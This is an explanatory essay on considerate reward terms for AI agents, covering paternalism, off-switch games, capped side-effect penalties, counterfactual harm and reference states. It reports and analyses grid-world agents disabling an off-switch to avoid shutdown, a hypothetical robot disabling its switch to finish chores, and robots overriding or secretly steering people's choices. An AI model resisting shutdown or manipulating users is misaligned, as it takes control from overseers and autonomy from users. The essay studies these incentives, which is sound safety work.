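The considerate term in that model depends only on the final state. Suppose the robot can use either a spare knife or the one the student would be using, and both choices take it the same number of steps. If the robot returns the knife afterward, the final state and the robot's reward are the same either way. A student at the counter might have waited three steps for the knife, but the model doesn't count that wait because the student hasn't started yet.

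A designer could partly fix this by including half-chopped onions in the initial state, along with a value function for the student who will finish them. The robot would then lose points for throwing the onions away. It still would not lose points for making the student wait or breaking their concentration.

The single-key factory experiment in the 2021 preprint by Alamdari and colleagues used a version of the reward for agents that act at the same time. With one other person, the acting agent's reward at each step is α₁ · r₁ + α₂ · E[r₂], where r₂ is the other person's reward at that step and E[r₂] is its average over the designer's guesses. If the student loses 1 point for each step spent waiting, the robot now loses α₂ points for that step.

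In the preprint's example, an agent carries a tool for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. If the agent puts the tool back at the end, it receives no penalty under the one-after-another model, but the simultaneous version penalizes it for delaying others.

The simultaneous version represents an interruption only through the reward the other person loses. If the student loses 1 point per step, then waiting three steps for a knife the robot has taken counts as no worse than spending three steps fetching the salt. To treat the interruption as worse, the designer would have to include the student's annoyance in r₂.

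In the sushi restaurant, the person eats while the agent is working, so the agent can take the dish before they get it. This example has a different limitation, which is that the person is only a process in the environment that removes dishes at the end of the belt, and the agent's reward does not account for the meal they lose.

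## When help becomes paternalism

If a robot throws out a student's cake so that the student will eat fruit instead, it overrides the student's choice for the student's own good. Philosophers call this paternalism, and a two-sided considerate term can reward it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another if:

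1. the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other has not consented to it; and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

A person who doesn't know what is happening has neither consented nor refused, so a robot that rearranges the kitchen while everyone is asleep meets the second condition. The third condition is harder to apply, because a robot may have no beliefs about welfare in the ordinary sense. But the considerate term can stand in for those beliefs. If the robot would leave the cake alone without that term, then it threw the cake out for the student's good, as the robot calculates it.

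Unwanted help is not always paternalism. A student may dislike finding their dishes washed, but they have lost no choice that mattered to them. Restricting one person for another's sake is usually not paternalism either. The garden fence kept Bob out to protect Alice's flowers, not for his own good. An exception is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls impure paternalism. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who have accepted the risk, so it is paternalistic towards the smokers.

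Nudges are harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. They call this "libertarian paternalism", but according to the encyclopedia entry, it is doubtful that nudges such as warning labels interfere with anyone's liberty. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which includes interfering with someone's decision-making and acting with indifference to their values. Under that definition, a robot that secretly moves food around could be acting paternalistically even if every option remains available.

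### Three premises

The argument that a two-sided term encourages paternalism has three premises:

1. The agent earns reward for a person's value as its own model calculates it.
2. The model can differ from what the person wants.
3. The person cannot refuse.

If all three are true, the agent can gain by acting against the person's choice.

The first premise is true because the considerate term contains only the value functions the designer supplied. The robot's reward therefore doesn't include how much the student actually enjoys dinner.

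The second premise is true of any realistic model, but under the break-even rule, a slightly wrong estimate matters only if it changes whether the robot acts.

A robot can gain by interfering even when its model of what someone wants is right, because people sometimes choose badly by their own standards. The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge they didn't know was damaged. A robot that knew exactly what this person wanted would still gain by holding them back. Weak paternalists accept this kind of interference, because the person's chosen means would defeat their own ends. Strong paternalists also accept interference when they think the ends themselves are mistaken. A robot with a wrong model goes further than either, because it can override someone's ends without anyone having judged those ends.

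The third premise needs some qualification. In the 2022 model, nobody else acts until the robot has finished, but a student can still put things back afterwards. If the designer's assumed policy for the student includes putting things back, the robot expects to achieve nothing by moving them, so it has no reason to try. The model can therefore represent resistance, but a student's objection counts only through its effect on later rewards.

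Letting everyone act at the same time would not change this. A student could say "stop", but the robot would lose reward for ignoring the student only if the designer had counted being ignored as a loss to the student. If the student could physically stop the robot, the robot might earn more reward by finishing before the student came in.

### Fruit or cake

How much the robot gains by overriding a choice depends on how the designer models choices. In a version of the cafeteria with invented numbers, the robot's model assumes that a student gains 5 points from fruit or 2 from cake, and loses 1 point for every step. The cake is one step away and the fruit is two. The student habitually takes whichever is nearer. The robot can leave the food alone, swap the fruit with the cake, or throw the cake away.

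| What the robot does | Value under the student's habit | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the food alone | 2 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Swaps fruit and cake | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Throws the cake away | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Under fixed-policy value, the swap that moves the fruit closer gains 3 points, all of which come from the student eating something different. Best-policy value is calculated as if the student would take the fruit anyway, so the swap gains only the saved step. If the robot loses 2 points by making the swap and the caring coefficient is 1, only the robot that models the student's habit makes it.

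The difference is sharper in the last row, where throwing the cake away gains 2 points under the habit and nothing under the best policy. In general, removing an option cannot raise someone's best-policy value unless it changes something else as well, because a person who acts as well as possible could already ignore an option they don't want. But fixed-policy value can rise when an option is removed, so the reward for steering people comes from modelling them by their habits.

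The robot gains by swapping the food only if the student's habit makes them choose differently after the swap. If the student always walks to the cake wherever it is, the swap only adds a step to their walk, which lowers the robot's reward. The robot could still gain by throwing the cake away, if the designer assumes that the student would then settle for fruit.

Under fixed-policy value, a nudge and a ban differ only in points. Swapping gains one point more than throwing the cake away, so the robot prefers the nudge if both actions carry the same penalty. If the penalty for swapping is 2 points larger, it throws the cake away instead. The robot may also have a reason to hide what it does. If the student would go back to the cake on learning why the fruit had moved, the robot keeps its 3 points only as long as the student doesn't find out. The robot has no such reason if telling people makes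 no difference. The encyclopedia entry cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default choice worked just as well after people learned its purpose.

Nudges are also supposed to serve goals people already have. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons. If this student actually values cake at 5 and fruit at 2, the swap lowers what they get from 4 points to 1, while the robot still records a gain of 3.

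Using best-policy value instead would protect the student's choice better, but the robot would get no reward for warning the person at the bridge, because this measure assumes the person already knows about the damage. A designer who wants the robot to warn people has to model them as capable of mistakes, which also gives the robot a reason to steer them.

### Would an uncertain robot ask?

Some researchers think a robot will ask people or leave the decision to them if it is uncertain what they want. The idea comes from assistance games, in which a person and a robot share one reward but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The paper proves that if the person decides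 rationally, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for the person.

The swap in the kitchen gives the student 3 points if they prefer fruit and takes away 3 if they prefer cake. If the robot is 80% sure that they prefer fruit, swapping without asking is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 points on average. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, because a student who prefers cake will say no. The robot should therefore ask, even though it is fairly confident.

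But this student takes whatever is nearer, so the robot may doubt their answer too. Let q be the probability that the student gives the answer that serves them best, whichever food they prefer. Asking is now worth 3q − 0.6, which is more than 1.8 only if q is above 0.8. Whatever its starting beliefs, if the robot favours the swap, it asks only when it expects the student to be right more often than the robot would be.

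The mathematics of the off-switch game supports this paternalist reasoning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences defers only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the toddler an off switch. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) found that an agent prefers not to ask, however uncertain it is, when the person is more likely to choose the worse option. So a robot that models people by their bad habits has less reason to ask them, and it is also rewarded for steering them.

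### When nothing can be learned

The reply fails for the considerate reward of 2022 even if people always answer correctly, because the designer fixes the distribution over value functions in advance and nothing anyone does can change it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves as if it were certain of the average. If the distribution gives a fixed 80% probability to the value function that favors fruit, the robot treats fruit as worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 points and cake as worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. The swap therefore gains 1.8 points, and it still does after the student has said "leave my cake alone".

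The worst-case version of the considerate term uses the lowest value instead of an average, so uncertainty does affect it. Before the swap, the lowest value is 1 point, for a student who prefers fruit but takes cake. After the swap, it is also 1 point, for a student who prefers cake but takes fruit. The robot gains nothing by swapping the food, but it has no reason to ask about it either.

Alamdari and colleagues treated other people as "just part of the environment". The off-switch paper also analysed the case where a person's decision to allow an action has nothing to do with how good the action is for them. In that case, the robot can never do better by waiting for that decision than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

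If the robot instead updates its beliefs, the student's objection can change what it does. Suppose a student who prefers cake would object nine times in ten and one who prefers fruit would object one time in ten. After an objection, the robot's confidence that the student prefers fruit drops from 80% to about 31%. The swap is now worth about −1.2 points, so the robot leaves the food alone. But if the robot assumes objections are mostly impulsive, and puts the chances at six in ten for cake and four in ten for fruit, its confidence only drops to about 73%, and it overrules the student. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that an assistance game requires a model of how people respond to the AI, and that earlier models could differ significantly from real behaviour. Even if the robot updates its beliefs about preferences, its designer still has to get this model of people's responses right.

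*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to language models. Its assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On household planning tasks, it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the users, so the results don't show how real people would answer.

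When simulated users could easily correct an answer to a question, the assistant often judged that asking first had no benefit. Skipping that step is sensible when the mistake is a wrong answer on a screen, but it means the user consents after the act, if at all. The calculation also weighs consent against the burden of asking. In the kitchen example, asking is worth 0.6 points more than swapping at once, so if the interruption takes more than 0.6 points from the student, the robot swaps without asking.

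A robot may leave people unable to stop it even when it updates its beliefs correctly by its own assumptions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes, and the robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone. At one point, a block on the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants, but for the other shape a block on the side and a block on top are equally good. The robot therefore considers a block on the side only twice as likely if the person wants the right shape as if they want the wrong one. If the robot initially gives the right shape a probability of b, the person's move can raise that to at most 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 20% rises to only a third, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. If the robot starts out more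 than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move the person can make at that point will stop the robot from building it.

To fix this, the researchers propose a robot that expects people to choose their moves partly to tell it something. They proved that in a certain class of games this lets the person convey any goal in one move, whatever the robot believed at first. They tested it only on the block-building example and acknowledged earlier concerns that such a robot may go wrong if the person isn't trying to communicate.

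A robot can also learn from behaviour that it caused. If it swaps the food and the student takes the fruit, the robot may conclude that the student likes fruit, when the student only took what was nearer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment may no longer apply once the AI has changed that environment.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders, which are sometimes mistaken. As the robot learned, it obeyed fewer orders, until it followed only those that were best for the person. When its model of the person's preferences was correct, the person was better off than with a robot that always obeyed. But when the model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse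 than one that always obeyed.

To catch this, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders. For each one, it checked whether it would have chosen the same action using an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone. If the actions differed too often, the robot treated its model as probably incomplete and kept obeying.

### A crossword solved for someone else

A model of a person's preferences can easily leave out who does the task. Suppose someone wants to solve a crossword, and their robot considers only how complete the grid is. If they tell it to leave the crossword alone, the robot can explain the order only by concluding that they dislike completed crosswords, and it might then erase the answers they have already written.

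As with the enjoyment of cooking, a designer can in principle include the satisfaction of solving the crossword in the person's value function, but getting the details right is harder. Suppose the grid has 30 answers, each answer costs the person 1 point of effort, and filling in the last one brings 40 points of satisfaction. A blank grid is worth 40 − 30 = 10 points to the person, and a grid the robot has completed is worth nothing, so the robot won't complete it. But a grid with one answer missing is worth 40 − 1 = 39 points, so the robot gains 29 points by filling in all but one answer and leaving that one to the person.

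To prevent this, the designer can record in the state who wrote each answer, and count the satisfaction only if the person wrote them all. Any help from the robot then removes the 10 points. This would be wrong for someone who is stuck on a single clue and wants to be told the answer.

It is also hard to know when doing something oneself matters. Suppose the same person has a tax form with 30 boxes. Each box takes them 1 point of effort to fill in, and submitting the form brings 40 points no matter who fills it in. A robot that fills it in saves them 30 points. To an observer, the form and the crossword look alike, because in both cases the person fills in boxes one at a time without help. They may have filled in their own tax forms for years only because nobody offered to do it.

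If a robot with fixed beliefs is 70% sure that a task is a puzzle and not a chore, it expects to gain 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10 = 2 points by completing it, so it does. If it could ask and get a reliable answer, it would expect 9 points, minus the penalty for interrupting. Asking is therefore worth much more here than in the cake example, and watching the person would be a poor substitute. But the answer may not stay true for long, since a student who enjoys cooking on Sunday may be glad to find dinner ready on Tuesday.

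People may also value making a decision themselves, whatever they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if someone's good includes being respected as an independent agent, measuring health or income cannot settle whether paternalism leaves them better off, because that is partly a question of values. It quotes Mill's view that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode". *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist users' stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term good, and who is entitled to define that good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes assistants already telling users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers.

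A designer could account for the value of deciding for oneself by subtracting points whenever the robot overrides someone. If overriding the student subtracts 4 points, the robot would no longer swap the food for a gain of 3, but it would still override the student for a gain of 5. Someone who thinks autonomy is one good among others may accept this approach and dispute only the size of the penalty. Many Kantians would reject it whatever the penalty, because they hold that one must always respect an adult's right to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones.

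## Penalizing losses without rewarding gains

Wasteful help, interference on someone's behalf and steering all arise because the agent is rewarded for other people's gains. A designer can remove that reward and keep the penalty for losses. The capped version of the considerate term does this by counting each person's final value only up to a reference level, so the agent gets no reward for raising it further.

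### How the cap works

In the version that Alamdari and colleagues gave in 2022, the reference level is V(s₀), a person's value in the initial state. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals b − max(b − a, 0), so the capped term can also be written as:

F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s₀) − Σ P(V) · max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0)

The agent can't change the first sum, and the second is the average loss, so the agent ranks final states only by how much people lose in them.

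Penalizing only losses changes what the agent does in several of the earlier examples. The robot no longer spends a step preheating the oven for the next cook, but it still closes the fridge, because an open fridge leaves that cook worse off than at the start. It also no longer builds the fence around Alice's garden. If her starting value already accounts for Bob walking over the flowers, keeping him out is a gain for her and earns nothing, while the detour he has to take is a loss and is penalized. Swapping the cake and the fruit also earns nothing.

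The cap also removes the incentive to interfere in a world that doesn't change by itself. A robot that walks straight out of the kitchen leaves everyone at their reference level, and no policy can score higher. If the world does change by itself, the initial state can be a poor reference, and the robot can again have an incentive to interfere.

The cap doesn't limit how much the agent gives up to prevent a loss. With a weight of 10 on Alice, the agent would take any detour that loses it fewer than 200 points to spare her a loss of 20.

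If the first sum is negative, the agent can still have a reason never to finish. A designer can subtract that sum so that an agent that has harmed nobody receives 0, but one that has done damage would still have a reason to delay its penalty.

### Charging for decreases or for any change

In a later revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues described a family of value-difference measures, to which the cap belongs. These all have the form

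d = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(reference state) − Vₓ(current state)),

where x runs over some sources of value, wₓ is the weight on each, and f determines how a difference counts. A positive difference is a loss. The "truncated" difference, f(d) = max(d, 0), charges for losses and ignores gains. The "absolute" difference, f(d) = |d|, charges for both.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, uses the truncated difference. It assigns each possible state of the world a value equal to how easily the agent can still reach it, and the penalty is the average reduction in these values. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2019), uses the absolute difference. It assigns each of a set of extra reward functions a value equal to how much reward the agent could obtain by pursuing that function from now on. The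 choice of f is separate from the choice of values, so a designer can also combine reachability with the absolute difference, or attainable utility with the truncated one.

Both methods were designed to measure the acting agent's own abilities. Applied to other people's value, they would treat a helper very differently:

| How a difference counts | Next cook saves 2 steps | Next cook loses 2 steps |
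|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | +2 | −2 |
| Truncated (the cap) | 0 | −2 |
| Absolute | −2 | −2 |

Penalizing the absolute difference gives the agent a reason to avoid helping others, even by accident. If a robot heats the oven for its own roast and the next cook wants to bake, the robot loses points for leaving the oven hot, so it may wait for the oven to cool. A robot assigned to clean the kitchen would lose points for every student who then cooks more easily. Krakovna and colleagues noted this drawback in their own setting, where penalizing all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only decreases.

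Turner and colleagues penalized increases in what an agent can achieve as well as decreases, because a penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. If an agent expects people to switch it off and stops them, it can achieve far more than if it had done nothing, which counts as an increase.

One test used a small grid world where the episode ended unless the agent disabled an off-switch within its first two steps. An agent that planned ahead with the full penalty left the switch alone. A variant that penalized only decreases disabled it, as did an agent using relative reachability. In the other four test worlds, which included a crate that could get stuck in a corner and a person in the agent's way, the decrease-only variant did as well as the full method.

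Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference when they compared the agent's abilities with those it would have had if it had done nothing all along. They added that the difference didn't hold in another test world, where an interrupted agent got stuck but the episode continued. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still gives a similar reason for penalizing any change, saying that this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The paper also lists three weaknesses of the original method. The method requires the agent to learn the best possible behaviour for every extra reward, offers no principled way to set the size of the penalty, and guarantees nothing about how often things go wrong.

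The argument about shutdown mostly doesn't apply to other people's value, because the robot doesn't become harder to switch off when a student can cook faster. An exception is a robot that disables its switch to finish the washing-up. The students are then better off than if it had stopped, so the cap imposes no penalty unless the designer has counted their ability to stop the robot as part of their value. A designer who worries about this could cap other people's value and separately penalize any change in the robot's own abilities.

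### Capping each person or capping the average

A designer also has to decide whether to apply the cap before or after averaging. Suppose two equally likely value functions both give the initial state 10 points. A change would raise the value to 16 under one function and lower it to 9 under the other.

| Rule | No change | Change | The agent's choice, if the change is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 12.5 | Makes the change |
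| Worst case | 10 | 9 | Leaves things alone |
| Cap each function, then average | 10 | 9.5 | Leaves things alone |
| Average, then cap | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

If the designer caps each function before averaging, the gain of 6 disappears and the loss of 1 remains. If the designer averages first, the gain outweighs the loss, and the cap removes only the surplus. Averaging first therefore lets the agent harm one person as long as it helps another at least as much. Alamdari and colleagues capped each function separately.

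This gives every value function something close to a veto. A change that lowers even one function with a probability above zero scores worse than leaving things alone, however much the other functions gain, so the agent won't make the change unless it has a reason of its own. Even then, its own task must gain more than the caring coefficient times the function's probability times the loss. In the example, at a coefficient of 1, that threshold is half a point.

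Giving each function a veto makes more sense when the functions belong to different people than when they are guesses about one person. If the two functions belong to Ana and Ben, capping each one stops the agent from offsetting Ben's loss with Ana's gain. But if both are guesses about Ana, the agent gives up a likely benefit to her because the change would be unwelcome if one guess were right. The problem grows with the number of guesses. If a change has an independent 5% chance of being unwelcome under each of 20 guesses, the chance that it is unwelcome under at least one is about 64%. With 100 guesses, it is over 99%.

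A designer who knows which functions belong to which person can avoid this by averaging the guesses about each person and then capping each average. The change from 10 and 10 to 16 and 9 is then penalized if the functions belong to two people, but not if they belong to one. In the one-person case, the agent still gets no reward for the change, but is free to make it if the task requires it.

The cap detects a loss to anyone, while the worst-case version detects only a loss to whoever ends up lowest. But the cap adds losses together, so one person's loss of 30 steps counts the same as a loss of one step for each of 30 equally likely people. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, suggested a further penalty when the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. The designer would have to list the protected groups in advance, and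 the list could include every very small group.

### Six agents and a doll

The 2022 experiment with six agents and one doll shows how the acting agent's behavior differs under these rules. That agent enters first and can choose where to leave the doll. Every agent loses 1 point per step and must exit the way it came in. The considerate term gives each agent equal probability, and the caring coefficient is 10. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a poster by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the experiment with a coefficient of 5.

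| Considerate term | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| None | Nowhere: it takes the doll away |
| Stand-in for the method of Krakovna and colleagues | At its own entrance |
| Expected value | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst case | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Cap on each function | Where it found the doll |

Under the cap, the agent leaves the doll in place because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

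An invented example shows why. Five people will enter a corridor at squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 12. The doll is at square 8, and carrying it is assumed to take no effort.

| Doll left at | Average walk | Longest walk | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 2 | 2.8 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Square 6 | 4.8 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Square 8 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The agent moves the doll to square 2 under the expected-value version and to square 6 under the worst-case version. Under the cap it leaves the doll at square 8, because moving it left lengthens one person's walk and moving it right lengthens the other four. It would also leave the doll at any other starting square between the outermost entrances. When people want different things from one object, the cap tends to keep the object where it started, even if moving it would save most of them many steps.

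### Losing cheap and welcome help

The cap permits gains but doesn't reward them. A robot whose task is to clean the kitchen can make cooking easier for everyone without penalty. But if it has two equally short ways out, and one passes a light that the next cook would like on, it has no reason to prefer either route, so it may or may not switch the light on.

The loss is greatest when helping would take the robot almost no effort. Under the cap, the robot leaves the oven off even if the designer is certain that the next cook wants to bake.

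People can still ask the robot for help. If a student tells it to preheat the oven, that becomes part of its task, and the cap doesn't apply to its task reward. So the cap removes only help that nobody requested. Losing that help matters little when asking is easy, but it matters a great deal to someone who is about to cross a damaged bridge and doesn't know they need a warning.

### Paying less for gains than for losses

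A designer can also choose a rate in between. Let k be the reward for a point gained, as a fraction of the penalty for a point lost. The considerate term then becomes:

F(s′) = Σ P(V) · [k · max(V(s′) − V(s₀), 0) − max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0)]

Apart from a constant, k = 1 gives the expected-value version, k = 0 gives the cap, and k = −1 gives the absolute difference. In the example with 16 and 9, the change scores (6k − 1)/2, so the agent makes it if k is above 1/6. In the corridor, moving the doll one square to the left saves four people a step each and adds one for the fifth, so the agent moves it only if k is above 1/4.

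Separate rates for gains and losses can also prevent wasteful help while still taking losses seriously. With a caring coefficient of α, the agent weighs gains at αk and losses at α. Suppose αk is at most 1, α is at least 1, and the value functions are correct and on a common scale. If an act would bring others gains of g and losses of l and lower the agent's own reward by c, the agent chooses it over leaving things alone only when αkg − αl is greater than c. Since g − l is at least αkg − αl, it also exceeds c, so the act raises the combined total.

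For example, with α = 4 and k = 1/4, the agent counts other people's gains at the same rate as its own points and their losses at four times that rate. It turns the oven on, because that takes it one step and saves someone else two. It doesn't walk four steps to save someone one step. But it refuses some changes that would raise the total, such as one that gives Ana 3 points and takes 1 from Ben.

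When the agent is unsure what someone wants, k determines how sure it must be before acting. Suppose an act gives a person as many points if the agent is right about them as it takes away if the agent is wrong. If the agent has probability p of being right, the act's expected score is above zero only if kp is greater than 1 − p, or p is greater than 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% at k = 1, 80% at k = 1/4 and 90% at k = 1/9. A robot with k = 1/4 that was 80% sure a student preferred fruit would therefore expect no gain from swapping it with the cake. Partial credit for gains raises the threshold for paternalism but doesn't rule it out, because a robot that was 95% sure could still expect to gain by swapping the food, whether or not it was right.

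Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, formalized a similar trade-off. They started from a common philosophical account, in which an act harms someone who would have been better off without it. They compared each outcome with the one a default action would have produced. Harm is the expected shortfall from that default outcome and benefit is the expected surplus over it, so the change in expected utility equals benefit minus harm. Their agent maximizes utility minus λ times the harm, so each unit of harm counts as much as 1 + λ units of benefit, which corresponds to k = 1/(1 + λ).

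One of their examples is an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she loses $2,000. An assistant that is averse enough to harm makes the trade instead. Under a strict cap, the assistant would get no reward for the trade. With any k above zero, it has some reason to help when helping is free and harms nobody.

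They also applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. With λ = 100, which makes k about 1/101, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the model, a lower dose could reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect. These figures depend on the model and its assumptions about how the same patient would have fared without the drug.

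### Harm hidden in an average

The cap can also miss counterfactual harm. Richens and colleagues compared two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. But half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while Treatment 1 harms none.

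A value function already averages over chance, so it gives each patient 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with either treatment. Under the cap, neither treatment counts as a loss. In the same way, an agent could save one vase, break another, and receive no penalty. To detect the harm, the designer has to use a causal model of what would have happened to each patient otherwise, and compare outcomes one by one before averaging.

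Data alone can't supply this, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) showed that when losses and gains have different weights, even ideal data generally don't determine which policy is best. With equal weights, the problem disappears, because only the average effect matters. In the example, a perfect trial of Treatment 2 that recorded only survival would be consistent with harm to between 0% and 20% of patients. The researchers therefore chose policies that limit the worst case. When they applied this method to an invasive heart test, the rules varied substantially with the relative weights and with the policy used for comparison. The researchers also faced a trade-off between the worst-case share of patients harmed and the worst-case share not saved.

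### Should the agent be rewarded for helping?

Two interpretations of the medical principle "first, do no harm" support a k below 1, but not the cap's k of zero. Richens and colleagues describe the principle as placing a doctor's responsibility not to harm patients above the responsibility to benefit them, but their formula still counts benefits. Ben-Michael and colleagues also interpret the principle as a difference in weight, so that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

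One argument for giving gains no weight is that gains to enough people could otherwise outweigh a serious loss to one person. Beckers and colleagues discuss the example of Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save five patients. If each life counts as 1 point and gains are weighted by k, taking his organs scores 5k − 1, so an agent would do it whenever k is above 1/5. A smaller positive k only raises the number of patients needed, so k must be 0 to rule this out for any number of patients.

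A designer who finds this decisive could still reward gains from acts that leave nobody worse off. The robot would then earn reward for sorting the shelves if that saved everyone steps, but not for changing 10 and 10 into 16 and 9. However, a tiny loss under one unlikely guess would cancel the reward for everybody else's gains.

Beckers and colleagues objected to measuring harm against doing nothing, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Treating nobody would look better than Treatment 2, even though Treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%. The objection applies fully to an agent that only minimizes harm. It applies to Richens and colleagues' formula only when λ is above 3, because Treatment 2 benefits 40% of patients and harms 10%.

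Their alternative, like that of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), uses a default level of utility that depends on the situation. An act causes harm only if it leaves someone below that level when another act would have left them better off. If the default is being cured, withholding an effective treatment is harmful. With the cap set at such a default, a robot would be rewarded for raising people to an acceptable level but no further, so it could help those who were badly off without improving everyone's life indefinitely. Beckers and colleagues also allowed for a range that is neither harmful nor beneficial, such as a birthday present costing between $15 and $20 when guests are expected to spend about that much.

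However, the choice of default utility can determine which option counts as less harmful. In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery offers a full cure, with a utility of 1, but carries a small risk of death. Surgery causes less expected harm if the default is full health, but medication causes less if the patient has got used to it and the default is 0.5. The designer would have to decide what people are entitled to expect, which is the kind of judgment that general penalties for side effects were meant to avoid.

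Alamdari and colleagues took a more demanding position in 2024, writing that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in a way that "contributes directly or indirectly towards maximizing the social welfare of the collective". A capped agent doesn't meet this standard because it has no reason to raise anyone's welfare above the reference level. Yet the same paper lists the cap among its three options, as the one that specifically penalizes negative side effects.

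The disagreement depends largely on how well the agent knows what people want and whether they can correct it. If it knows little and they can't object, as in the 2022 model, rewarding it for their gains mostly means rewarding it for acting on the designer's guesses, so a low k is safer. If people can easily refuse or undo its help, the cap prevents more benefit than harm.

Even under a strict cap, an agent can still have a reason to step in when something goes wrong, depending on what it compares the result with. When a pan catches fire, turning off the stove prevents a loss if the comparison is with the kitchen before the fire. It counts as a gain if the comparison is with the kitchen after the fire has burned unattended, and the agent then gets no reward for it.

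## Choosing the state to compare with

Whether a one-sided penalty gives a robot any reason to put out a burning pan depends on the reference state, meaning the state with which the designer compares the outcome of the robot's actions. When Krakovna and colleagues revised their 2018 paper the following year, they compared three candidates:

- **Initial state:** the state in which the agent started.
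- **Never-acted state:** the state the world would be in by now if the agent had followed the baseline policy, usually doing nothing, from the start.
- **Skipped-action state:** the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, but had acted as it really did before that.

The pan is still on fire in both the never-acted and skipped-action states, so only comparing with the initial state gives the robot a reason to turn off the stove.

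The candidates also require different amounts of knowledge. An agent can record the initial state when it starts. The never-acted state requires it to predict how the world would have developed without it over the whole run. In its simplest form, the skipped-action state requires a prediction for only one step.

### Tests in three grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning with a penalty for moving the world away from the reference state. The penalties measured what the agent itself could still do, so these tests give no direct evidence about other people's value. The measures included relative reachability, attainable utility, and a simpler one, unreachability, which is how hard it would be to get back to the reference state. The researchers combined each measure with each reference state, and also varied the discounting and whether gains counted as well as losses.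 Training lasted 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

Each world had a score that the agent never saw, scaled so that 0 meant the undesired behaviour and 1 the desired one. For every penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A result of 0 means none of the eight weights worked. A result of 1 is weaker evidence, because a designer in a real kitchen has no hidden score to use for tuning the weight.

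One world was the sushi restaurant, where the agent could take a dish that a customer was about to eat. In another, a conveyor belt carried a vase towards a fall, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. The third was the world with a box that the agent could push into a corner for good. With discounted relative reachability, the agents behaved as follows:

| Reference state | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
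|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Takes the dish | Saves the vase | Keeps the box movable |
| Never-acted | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Keeps the box movable |
| Skipped-action | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase | Keeps the box movable |

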